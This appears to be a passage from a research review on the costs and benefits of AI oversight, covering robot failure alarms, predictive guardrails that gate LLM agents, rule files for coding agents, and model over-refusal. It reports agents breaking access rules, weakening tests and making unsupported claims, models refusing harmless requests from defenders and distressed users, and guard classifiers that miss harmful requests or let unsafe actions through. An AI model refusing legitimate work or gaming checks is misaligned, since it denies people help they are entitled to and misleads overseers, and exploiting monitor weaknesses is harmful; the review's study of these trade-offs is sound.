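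The analysis assumed a penalty of ten successful runs per reset, which is high. The researchers also tried penalties from twenty runs down to two. Even at two, the steps-since-progress alarm added 0.055 resets per task. By the same formula, the alarm would break even only if a reset counted for less than about 0.8 of a successful run, which is plausible in a simulator but less so in a real kitchen.

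The formula also leaves out damage. In these simulations a failure only wasted time, but a real arm may drop a glass or injure someone. If each failure also did damage equivalent to 0.6 of a reset, and the alarm always came early enough to prevent it, the steps-since-progress alarm would break even. The negative result is therefore little evidence about alarms that prevent accidents rather than save time.

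When the same alarms triggered the scripted recovery instead of a reset, the extra losses fell to between a third and a thirteenth of what they had been. Still, none of the alarms was clearly better than never intervening on the two main sets of tasks.

Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, found clear gains with a response of this kind. Their alarm makes the arm retrace its recent movements and try again. On a benchmark of long tasks, success rose from 61.0% to 68.4% for a small model called SmolVLA, from 85.3% to 92.4% for π0-FAST, and from 94.7% to 96.3% for π0.5. Retracing used up steps, but the researchers doubled the usual time limit for runs both with and without the alarm. They counted only whether the arm finished, so a false alarm that merely delayed a good run did not lower the measured success rate.

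Retreating could still lower the success rate. With π0.5, a lower alarm threshold and retreats of up to 150 steps reduced success by 1.9 points, while 50-step retreats at the same threshold raised it by 0.8. On an easier set of tasks, π0.5 succeeded 99.2% of the time without help. Landeg and Tambe point out that disrupting 1% of those successes would lose more than rescuing every failure would gain.

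In *CheckVLA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried a still milder response, rewriting the rest of a planned movement when the camera images differed from what the plan predicted. They set the alarm threshold to limit unnecessary first interventions to 5% of successful runs. Average success was 31.5% with the alarm and a basic rewrite, compared with 27.6% when the robot replanned at regular intervals about as often. These robots failed on most tasks, so there were few successes that an unnecessary intervention could spoil.

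A more capable supervisor can also correct the robot as well as sound an alarm. In *Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra watched a robot model through its cameras, reworded the instruction when progress stalled, and briefly took over the arm if that failed. Success on 200 simulated household scenes rose from 57.5% to 70.5%, with 37 scenes changing from failure to success and 11 from success to failure. In a control run with no supervisor, where the robot was just given the original instruction again at intervals, 17 scenes changed to success and 19 to failure, so much of the change in both directions was ordinary variation between runs. All 11 scenes lost under supervision also failed in the control, so it is doubtful that the supervisor caused those losses.

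The gain came with a delay that success rates don't measure. Astra received an average of 71 requests per run, and waiting for its replies took up 87% of the elapsed time. If time were penalized as in *RESCUE*, that delay would count against the supervisor even on runs where it only watched.

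## Guardrails that predict the consequences of an agent's actions

Most of the harm in the preceding sections was to usefulness, with agents finishing fewer tasks and robots taking longer. People may accept that loss if the oversight prevents dangerous actions. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested guardrails that forecast what an agent's next action will lead to. In one setting, two of the four agents scored worse on safety with the forecasts than without them.

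### Forecasts as advice and as a gate

The forecasts came from a "world model", here a language model that predicts what an action will change. It received the task so far, the agent's proposed action and the safety rules, and returned a risk judgement, the rules the action might break, and an explanation. The design follows *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which aimed for a guardrail that could foresee delayed harm. Deleting log files, for example, does no visible damage until someone needs them for an audit. In the main tests, the same model served as both agent and predictor.

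Zhao and colleagues compared three settings:

- With no prediction, the agent acts on its own judgement.
- With advice, the agent may ask for a forecast before it acts, and then does as it likes.
- With a gate, the system checks the agent's proposed actions itself. If the forecast is too risky, it blocks the action and returns the explanation, and the agent has to propose another action, which the system also checks.

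Four agents worked on two benchmarks. The digital tasks come from *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026). They cover fields such as finance and healthcare, and each includes tools and records that the agent is forbidden to use. Zhao and colleagues scored the agents' work on these tasks from 0 to 100 on three measures. *Safety adherence* falls with each forbidden tool use, record access or disclosure. *Task completion* gives partial credit for unfinished work. *Action validity* measures whether the agent used suitable tools on the right records without needless steps. Neither advice nor the gate changed action validity by more than 3 points for any agent, so the table below omits it.

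The household tasks come from *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a set of 161 simulated scenarios. The simulator checks safety at the moment it matters, so an agent that puts an apple on a dirty plate and wipes the plate afterwards fails the check. *Task success* is the share of runs that reach the goal, safely or not. *Safe success* is the share that reach the goal and demonstrably pass the safety checks. *Action failure*, which does not measure danger, is the share of attempted actions that could not be carried out, such as switching off an object that has no switch.

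### Digital tasks

| Agent | Safety: no prediction | Safety: advice | Safety: gate | Completion: no prediction | Completion: advice | Completion: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 | 83.63 | 84.42 | 82.41 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 | 70.12 | 72.20 | 88.07 | 88.21 | 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 62.54 | 74.50 | 85.69 | 84.22 | 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.51 | 75.12 | 78.29 | 89.81 | 83.31 | 85.15 |

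The gate raised safety adherence for all four agents, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. With the gate, task completion fell noticeably for GLM and Terra and slightly for Qwen, but did not fall for Gemini. Advice lowered safety for Qwen and GLM and raised it for Gemini and Terra.

The researchers give no confidence intervals, but they report three separate safety scores for Qwen without predictions: 76.81, 77.40 and 78.79. Differences of about 2 points, including the effects of advice on GLM and Gemini, may therefore be due to chance. Qwen's loss is more convincing because it recurred when other models made the predictions. Its score fell from 78.79 to 72.89 with advice from Gemini, and from 77.40 to 72.62 with advice from a DeepSeek model. All three of Qwen's scores with advice are below all three without, so the advice probably made it less safe.

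The reason may be false reassurance. In one run, an agent drafted a compliance report and asked for a forecast because filing the report was irreversible. The forecast put the risk at zero, the agent filed the report, and the evaluation recorded a breach of an access rule. The agent might have filed it anyway, so this case is only an illustration. Agents asked for advice in 25% to 47% of digital runs, and their next action differed from the original proposal about nine times in ten. But Zhao and colleagues recorded a change from unsafe to safe in at most 20% of cases, and in none for Terra.

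More accurate forecasts alone might not fix this. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents try moves in an exact copy of a game or simulated room before making them. Most models, apart from the GPT-5 family, did worse on average with the copy than without it.

### Household tasks

| Agent | Safe success: no prediction | Safe success: gate | Task success: no prediction | Task success: gate | Action failure: no prediction | Action failure: gate |
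|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.98% | 22.36% | 77.64% | 77.64% | 21.76% | 17.01% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.38% | 32.98% | 96.18% | 92.55% | 9.92% | 11.30% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.29% | 21.15% | 98.68% | 94.23% | 8.35% | 8.62% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.50% | 26.00% | 97.50% | 94.00% | 6.08% | 12.66% |

Here the gate appears to have made Gemini much safer and GLM less safe, but neither result is reliable. Gemini's percentages are consistent with 32 safe successes in 157 scored runs without the gate and 31 in 94 with it, so the rate rose almost entirely because fewer runs were scored. If the missing runs were mostly difficult ones, the gain is an artefact of which runs were scored. GLM's percentages are consistent with 43 safe successes in 152 runs without the gate and 33 in 156 with it, a difference that would occur by chance about one time in seven.

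Terra's results in the advice setting also indicate how much noise there is. Terra requested no forecasts on household tasks, so forecasts cannot have caused the difference between its safe success of 22.0% in that setting and 27.5% with no prediction.

With the gate, Terra's action failures doubled, from 6.08% to 12.66%, though this doesn't mean it did twice as many dangerous things. One possible cause is that a blocked agent tries substitutes that don't work. In one recorded run, the gate stopped an agent from pouring water next to a live power strip and returned advice to switch the strip off first. The simulator's power strip had no working switch, so that action failed, and the agent proposed pouring again. This time the predictor put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, although its explanation still mentioned the live strip. The gate let the agent pour, and the run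 failed both the safety check and the task.

The gate also raised average use on digital tasks from about 135,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) to 850,000 per task, or 6.3 times as many. On household tasks, it used 3.2 times as many.

Chen and colleagues had reported far better results for their own guardrail. On a test in which web pages contained an attacker's instructions, it raised the share of runs that complied with safety policy from 54.8% to 97.6%, and task success from 63.1% to 97.6%. Those agents were under attack, so there was more harm to prevent, and ignoring the attacker probably also kept them on task. The results also depended on which predictor the guardrail used. On their other benchmark, two of the six raised task success by 13 and 16 points, while the other four changed it by between −3 and +2 points.

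### Sham predictions

If a guardrail works because its forecasts are informative, spoiling the forecasts should remove the benefit. Zhao and colleagues tested this on the digital tasks with the gate in place, using five sham conditions. Four changed the explanation by deleting it, replacing it with an unrelated sentence, garbling its key words, or substituting filler of about the same length. The fifth reversed the whole forecast, so the gate let through actions predicted to be risky and blocked those predicted to be safe.

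When an unrelated sentence replaced the genuine explanation, Qwen's safety adherence rose from 85.10 to 88.56, but its task completion fell from 82.41 to 71.92. GLM also scored higher on safety and lower on completion when the explanation was missing, unrelated or garbled. The same three changes lowered both scores for Gemini.

The researchers conclude that agents do not faithfully use what the predictions contain. That is a fair reading of the explanations, but those four shams left the predictor's verdict intact, so the gate still blocked the actions that the real forecast had marked as risky. The results therefore show that Qwen and GLM did not need the explanation to score well on safety, but not how much the verdict mattered. The explanation did matter for usefulness, presumably because an agent that doesn't know why the gate blocked it can't easily find an acceptable alternative. *ToolSafe*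 (2026) found that agents given a guardrail's full feedback were safer and more useful than agents given only its safety rating, which agrees with the Gemini result.

The reversed forecast was the only test of the verdict. The table compares this condition with the genuine forecast and with a "sandbox" condition, in which the system ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and reported what happened. Each cell gives safety adherence, then task completion.

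| Feedback | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Gate, genuine forecast | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Gate, sandbox result | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |
| Gate, reversed forecast | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |

The reversed gate has the best safety score in every column, including one perfect score, because the agents did almost nothing under it and so had few chances to break rules. Liu and colleagues, who built the benchmark, found that violations rise with the number of actions an agent takes. Any layer that blocks enough actions will therefore improve the safety score, whether or not it blocks the right ones. The genuine gate lowered Qwen's completion score by only 1.2 points, so inactivity is unlikely to explain all of Qwen's safety gain. It may explain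 more of the gain for GLM, whose completion score fell by 8.4 points. The study did not include a gate that blocked actions at random as often as the genuine one, which would have separated the effect of blocking the right actions from the effect of simply blocking many.

A general safety prompt can have the same effect as a reversed gate. When Chen and colleagues gave an agent only such a prompt, its compliance on tasks with delayed risks rose from 93.2% to 100%, but its success rate fell from 22.7% to 2.3%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 44 tasks, which would mean three fewer violations and nine fewer successes.

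Gemini scored 10 points higher on safety with the sandbox results than with the genuine forecast and completed slightly more of its tasks, so inaccurate forecasts had probably been holding it back. Qwen and GLM gained nothing. A sandbox checks one action at a time, so an agent can pass that check and still break a rule several steps later. Forecasts are also weaker at this range. On recorded runs, several of the predictors missed more of the risky actions when predicting later steps than when predicting the next one.

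### New unsafe actions from written rules

Average scores can't show whether a layer causes new violations. Dai and Wang (2026) looked for these directly in *AgentGuard*. From 461 recorded failures of coding agents, they derived 15 rules, such as not weakening a test to make it pass. They gave the relevant rules to Claude Code (running Claude Haiku 4.5) as instructions, without enforcing them. The agent attempted each of 100 tasks three times with the rules and three times without. Every task contained one planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file.

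Abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7% of runs. This includes unsafe commands, changes outside the task and unsupported claims. Full success, which requires handling the planted problem and finishing all the legitimate work without abnormal behaviour, rose from 21.7% to 35.0% of runs (95% interval for the gain of 5.3 to 21.7 points). The agent also refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3% of runs, up from none.

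Three reviewers then judged what the rules had changed in each of the 300 runs that used them.

| Effect of the rules | Runs |
|---|---|
| Prevented abnormal behaviour, with no legitimate work lost | 100 |
| Prevented abnormal behaviour, but legitimate work lost | 29 |
| No effect | 139 |
| Legitimate work lost only | 25 |
| New abnormal behaviour | 6 |
| New abnormal behaviour and legitimate work lost | 1 |

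The totals are 129 safety gains and 32 adverse effects, but they don't measure the same thing. For safety alone, there were 129 gains and 7 losses. The reviewers also found losses on legitimate work in 55 runs, 29 of which are counted among the 129 safety gains.

The seven new problems are direct evidence that a layer can introduce unsafe behaviour, although some of them, and some of the 129 gains, are probably ordinary variation between runs. The overall balance is too lopsided to be explained by such variation, since 41 tasks had abnormal runs only without the rules and 3 only with them. A bigger worry is that the reviewers could see which runs had used the rules, so they could have shared a bias even though they agreed closely with one another. The planted problems also gave the rules something to prevent in every task, so the balance in ordinary work could be quite different.

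*RAIL Guard* (2026) reports 31 cases where an agent revised its plan after safety feedback, and in none of them did the agent switch to a different unsafe tool call. But if such switches happened at AgentGuard's rate of 7 in 300, a sample of 31 would contain none about half the time.

Rules can also do damage when there is little to prevent. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) gave four coding agents a file of rules and found no bugs of the targeted kinds with or without it. With the rules, the agents' code passed 90.9% of hidden tests, down from 98.2%. Nearly all of the drop came from Codex CLI, which fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Two of the rules conflicted on these tasks: one required an extra safeguard, and the other required the agent to do exactly what the task asked. The other three agents followed the task.

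### A guardrail that changed three runs in 45

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested a guardrail on ordinary computer tasks that contained a trap. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear YouTube from the browser history, which also holds other sites with "youtube" in their addresses. In another, the user asks it to upload a project whose folder contains a file of secret keys. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could do the original versions of these tasks. A second model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, reviewed each action before it took effect and sent back feedback if it blocked one. The run ended after three blocked proposals in a row.

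| Outcome | No guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Finished safely | 28 (62.2%) | 28 (62.2%) |
| Finished unsafely | 17 (37.8%) | 15 (33.3%) |
| Stopped by the guardrail | – | 2 (4.4%) |

The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one, stopped another unsafe run, and stopped one run that had succeeded without it. The number of runs completed safely therefore did not change. If stopping is better than finishing unsafely, the results slightly favour the guardrail, but three changed runs are too few to distinguish its effect from chance.

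The 15 remaining unsafe runs are the clearer result. In a separate test on single actions, the same guardrail correctly classified 79.9% of actions as allowed, unrelated or unsafe, but only 50.0% of actions taken from the tasks with traps.

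## Models that refuse harmless requests

Developers also train chat models to decline dangerous requests without a separate guardrail. This training can cause false alarms, called over-refusals, in which the model declines a harmless request. Researchers have measured in great detail how often this happens, but they know much less about what happens to the people who are refused.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

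The usual test mixes harmless prompts that look dangerous with prompts that are actually harmful. Kim and Kim (2026) give a typical pair in *Refuse without Refusal*: "How do I blow up a balloon?" and "How do I blow up a house?" Without the harmful prompts, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

Two older benchmarks are still widely used. XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. One of the safe prompts asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 declined on the grounds that it could not help harm "any living being, including a Python process". OR-Bench, which Cui and colleagues released in 2024, has about 80,000 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

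A second model usually judges the replies. For *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) had a judge label each reply as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. They then calculated two rates:

over-refusal rate = refusals of harmless prompts ÷ harmless prompts

harmful compliance rate = unsafe replies to harmful prompts ÷ harmful prompts

The over-refusal rate is more reliable than the harmful-compliance rate. When a second judge from another model family labelled the same replies, the two judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990. Their harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.356, because the judges disagreed about replies that gave a warning and then helped a little.

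### Rates in 2026

Al Hasan and Biswas's May 2026 audit covers more than 7 million replies from models that anyone can download. The table shows seven of these models. BOLD is a set of ordinary prompts taken from Wikipedia about people and groups.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused, OR-Bench | Harmless prompts refused, BOLD | Harmful prompts answered unsafely, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 0.62% | 11.70% |
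| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 2.80% | 0.30% |
| Llama-2-7B | 10.38% | 8.87% | 0.00% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 2.37% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.26% | 0.01% | 4.36% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 0.00% | 29.71% |

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that over-refusal and harmful compliance are almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.03 across models. That figure depends heavily on Airavata, a small model for Indian languages that did badly on both. Without it, the published OR-Bench rates give a correlation of about −0.38, so among the other models, those that refused more harmless prompts tended to answer fewer harmful ones.

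The audit's XSTest rates are probably too low, because it seems to have divided refusals by all 450 of the benchmark's prompts instead of the 250 safe ones. Llama-3-8B's rate of 4.22% equals 19 out of 450 but doesn't match any whole number out of 250, and the other models' rates fit the same pattern. If all 19 refusals were of safe prompts, the true rate is 7.6%.

None of these models is close to the current frontier. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer ones as agents on long tasks, averaging 14.7 turns. Over-refusal rates were 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 12% for GPT-5.6 Terra, 17% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 33% for Mistral Large 3. Mistral's agent also had the highest rate of unsafe completions, at 58%. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that 72 models refused an average of 11.9% of harmless instructions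 to a care robot, and that how often a model did so was almost uncorrelated with how often it carried out harmful ones. Poor judgement can evidently produce both kinds of error, but a comparison between models does not show what happens when a developer makes one model more cautious.

Refusal rates depend at least as much on the subject of the request as on the model. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a set of 610 conversations about mental health, Claude Opus 5 refused 10 and Claude Fable 5 refused 3, while the other 18 models refused none. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to four models in nine languages, and GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of them. The older GPT-4o refused none in English but 2% in Zulu. By contrast, *RefusalBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of harmless biology prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. Those rates come from only 12 prompts, each tried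 five times, so they are a poor guide to biology questions in general.

### Where over-refusal comes from

Models refuse harmless requests partly because they have to judge on uncertain evidence whether a request is dangerous. Training that penalises a harmful answer more than a needless refusal makes them refuse at lower levels of suspicion. Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal rates were more alike within a family of models than between families, and they attribute this to each developer's training choices. With so few generations per family, the difference was not statistically significant.

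Another cause is that models learn to react to surface cues, such as the words "blow up". Kim and Kim traced part of this to the stock sentences in safety-training data, where a typical reply to a harmful request begins with a sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then explains why. They trained small models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, and changed only the form of the safety replies. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. OKTest is another set of harmless prompts, and AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful ones.

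| Safety replies in training | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, OKTest | Harmful answered, AdvBench | Harmful answered, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and reason | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason that names the request | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

Removing the stock refusal nearly doubled the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered. Kim and Kim argue that repeating a fixed opening across many harmful prompts teaches the model to link that opening with risky words instead of with the meaning of the request. Two further experiments support this explanation. When they replaced the refusal with "Thank you for asking!", the model answered only 44% of the harmless XSTest prompts, although the phrase is not a refusal. They also tried adding the stock refusal only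 to the roughly 51 training replies about requests containing the word "shoot". The model then answered 72% of harmless questions with that word, down from 88%, while its answers about drugs, killing and stealing hardly changed. It also answered fewer questions about money, which the explanation does not account for.

The gain in helpfulness may have come with some loss of safety. Compliance with the harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct rose from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for a Mistral model. However, on four tests with disguised harmful requests, the models trained on reasons alone were as safe as the others. All of these models were small and had little safety training, so the size of the effect in a commercial system is unknown.

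Individual words only partly explain why models refuse harmless requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined requests from people defending computer systems. Models refused 30.5% of the requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest. But the published rates imply that only about 5% of requests contained such words, so nearly nine in ten refusals were of requests without them. A classifier using the overall meaning of a request predicted refusals well (AUROC 0.827), while one using keywords and statements of authorisation did little better than chance (0.572).

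Other cues for refusal are harder to explain. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a certain payoff and a gamble. On one version of the task, Claude Opus 5.5 or its safety filter refused 89% of requests when the gamble came first, but 1% when the certain payoff came first. Al Hasan and Biswas found that mentions of identity can also trigger refusals. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a message whose writer was proud to be Jewish, calling it potentially discriminatory.

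### Guard models and extra documents

Separate filters such as Llama Guard, often called guard models, can classify a request partly by text that has no bearing on its safety. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five guard models and 6,795 harmful requests. It added five Wikipedia passages to each request, the way a service adds documents it has looked up before answering.

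When the five guards also received passages found by a search on the request, they changed their verdict on 10.9% of requests on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. The share of harmful requests they missed rose by 7.3 percentage points. Passages chosen at random also changed verdicts, less often than the retrieved passages for three of the guards and more often for the other two. A single passage was enough to cause most of the changes.

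Adding encyclopedia text changed the guards' verdicts on about 14% of 1,569 harmless requests that looked dangerous. Two-thirds of those changes were corrections, so the text reduced over-refusal. The researchers suggest that guards associate encyclopedia prose with safe content, which would explain why it made them more lenient towards both harmful and harmless requests. A developer who tests guards on bare requests may therefore overestimate both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate for a service that adds documents.

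### What a refusal costs

The person who wanted to stop a Python process can find the command elsewhere in a minute, but a refusal does more harm when someone needs help immediately. Campbell and colleagues studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so all the requests were legitimate. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing weaknesses before an attacker finds them), 34.3% about analysing malicious software, and none about reading logs. These refusals include vague, generic advice, and newer models may behave differently.

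We cannot tell from those rates whether any team lost a system because of a refusal. Campbell and colleagues also compared the teams' refusal rates with their scores, but a team under heavy attack may both score badly and ask more about malicious software, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of refusals. They argue that refusals burden defenders more than attackers, who can choose models without safeguards. This is plausible, but they infer it from incentives and did not measure it.

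A refusal can feel like a rejection to people who use chatbots for mental health support. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 such users, 13 of whom had experienced a refusal, and interviewed six users and ten mental health professionals. One user told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, and it replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. Others described shame, anger or a sense of losing a friend.

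The professionals rated example refusals more favourably than users did, at 4.07 compared with 3.64 on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Several said that nobody can predict how a distressed person will take a chatbot's reply, so referring that person to a human is safest. Both groups judged examples drawn mostly from complaints in news stories and on Reddit, which probably made refusals look worse than they usually are.

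The professionals' case for referral is weaker if people do not act on the referral. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) notes that only a minority of people call a crisis line when one appears in their search results about suicide, and that people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help. For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues surveyed 53 Americans who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. More than half had never tried a helpline, and about a third said they had no access to a professional or a friend at the time. For such people, the alternative to the chatbot may be no help at all. But a bad answer from the chatbot could be fatal to someone who is suicidal.

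### What people do after a refusal

The users Tang and colleagues interviewed reacted to refusals in different ways. One was angry at first but later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help. Another came to accept the refusal but "still felt like nobody could help me". A third switched to Gemini, which gave her some guidance. Six interviews are too few to show how common these reactions are.

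Larger experiments have measured opinions rather than actions. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a mixture of true answers, false answers and, in most groups, refusals. People were least satisfied with the refusals, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones. Explaining a refusal helped only when refusals were infrequent. These refusals were for lack of knowledge, not for safety, but the result suggests that satisfaction is a poor measure of the harm a refusal does, since a false answer can do more damage than no answer. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared ways of handling sensitive requests and found that people reacted worst to flat refusals and least negatively to partial help.

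Chat logs are of limited use here. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) points out that a person may end a conversation because they got what they wanted or because they gave up. If they go to another service, the first company's logs will not show it.

Less guarded tools are easy to find. *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by 10a Labs (2026), counted 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed on one popular download site. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers and found that some chose uncensored models for horror stories or erotic role-play. Many members still preferred commercial systems for their efficiency and greater ability. This evidence doesn't show how many people switched to less guarded tools because of a refusal, or whether they were worse off afterwards.

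No published study appears to have followed a large group of refused users and recorded how many reword the request, give up or go elsewhere, and what happens to them. Claims that over-refusal drives people to more dangerous tools, or that it does them little harm, are therefore guesses.

### Why a refusal rate is not a net effect

An over-refusal benchmark records that a model declined, but not what it would have replied. If the reply would have been wrong, the user lost little from the refusal and may even have benefited. In *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate environments, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41% of items and passed 45% of those it answered. If the refused items were as hard as the answered ones, fewer than half of the refusals prevented a good answer.

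Benchmark prompts also differ from ordinary traffic, and the difference can reverse a ranking. On OR-Bench, Airavata refused about four times as many harmless prompts as Llama-2-7B. On BOLD, Llama-2-7B refused about 14 times as many as Airavata. Suppose a share *s* of a service's harmless requests resemble OR-Bench and the rest resemble BOLD. The two models then refuse equally often when:

0.62 + 40.08*s* = 8.87 + 1.51*s*

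If the share of harmless requests that look dangerous, *s*, is below 0.21, as seems likely for most services, Airavata refuses fewer harmless users in total, even though it scores far worse on the over-refusal benchmark. BOLD only roughly approximates real traffic, because its prompts are not questions from users.

Finally, a refusal rate gives every refusal the same weight. Refusing the balloon question counts as much as refusing to help a defender whose network is under attack, so a model could improve its score by answering many trivial questions while still refusing the few that matter most.

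### Refusals as the price of preventing severe harm

False refusals can be justified in principle, but only if they help prevent rare but severe harm. On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of harmless prompts and Llama-3-8B refused 11.12%, yet Qwen did no worse on the harmful ones. At least on that benchmark, most of Llama's false refusals did not improve safety.

Justifying a stricter setting requires weighing harms against false alarms, as in the earlier example of a million requests. Here, though, only the additional harms it prevents and the additional harmless requests it refuses, compared with a looser setting, should be counted.

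In Kim and Kim's results for Llama-3.1-8B, adding the stock refusal to training on reasons stopped another 4% of the harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct but led the model to refuse another 32% of the harmless ones in XSTest. If one in 1,000 dangerous-looking requests is harmful, that is about 8,000 extra false refusals for each extra harmful request stopped (0.32 × 999 ÷ 0.04). If only a fifth of the stopped requests would have led to harm, there are 40,000 extra false refusals per harm prevented, which only a very severe harm could justify. On AdvBench the stock refusal stopped no additional harmful requests, so by that measure no harm would be severe enough to justify it.

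*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging security requests partly by the harm they could contribute to, their value for defence and how often legitimate users make them. These are the right kinds of quantities, but they still have to be estimated. Developers can estimate the number of false refusals from their own traffic. The share of refused requests that would have led to harm is much harder to estimate, because a refusal, like a filter's block, removes the evidence of what would have happened.

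## The biology filter on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it added a filter that passed most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company knew that many of these requests would be harmless, but argued that the alternative was to delay the release. The case for the filter depends heavily on whether a delayed release is the right comparison.

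### From a narrow filter to a broad one

Anthropic's earlier biology filters were narrow. In 2025, co-founder Jared Kaplan told TIME that the company was trying to block only "the most pernicious" misuses, not every possible weapon (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

By June 2026 Anthropic no longer thought this was enough, because well-resourced groups might seek help with risky research and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. Models of Fable's class beat specialised protein models without explicit training for the task. Gene therapy researchers need this skill, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

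Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some of the filters lifted. Anthropic offers it to organisations it has vetted, but most people can't use it.

### The classifier and the fallback

The filter is a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests and responses. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic explains that it writes a "constitution" for the classifier, a set of rules about which content to allow and which to block. It then trains the classifier on examples it produces from those rules. Under the rules, the classifier also blocks a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless. At launch, this margin included almost all of biology.

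The classifier also checks files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text the user never typed can trigger it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, users of its apps see a notice when the classifier is triggered, and the weaker model handles the rest of the conversation unless they switch back. Developers who use Fable through its API get no answer to a blocked request unless they have set up a fallback. Anthropic charges for blocked biology requests, even if the block comes before any output, to make coordinated attacks on the filter more expensive.

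*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI measured the fallback's effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable scored 93.18% when Opus answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when every block counted as a failure, so Opus correctly answered nearly 38% of the questions. An unfiltered Fable could have scored at most 6.8 points higher than the two models combined, so users lost little accuracy to the fallback on this exam.

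The filter can reduce performance more on harder tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone and 17.6% of those where the filter brought in Opus. But the two groups contain different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure the filter's effect.

The fallbacks also affected mainly a few kinds of user. Anthropic reported that all of Fable's filters together interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions. But Vals AI found that Fable refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, so a virologist would hardly ever get an answer from it.

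### Accurate classifiers and broad rules

Classifiers of this type can refuse very few requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their system raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described a successor that refused 0.05% of production traffic and needed a fortieth of the computing used by their baseline classifier.

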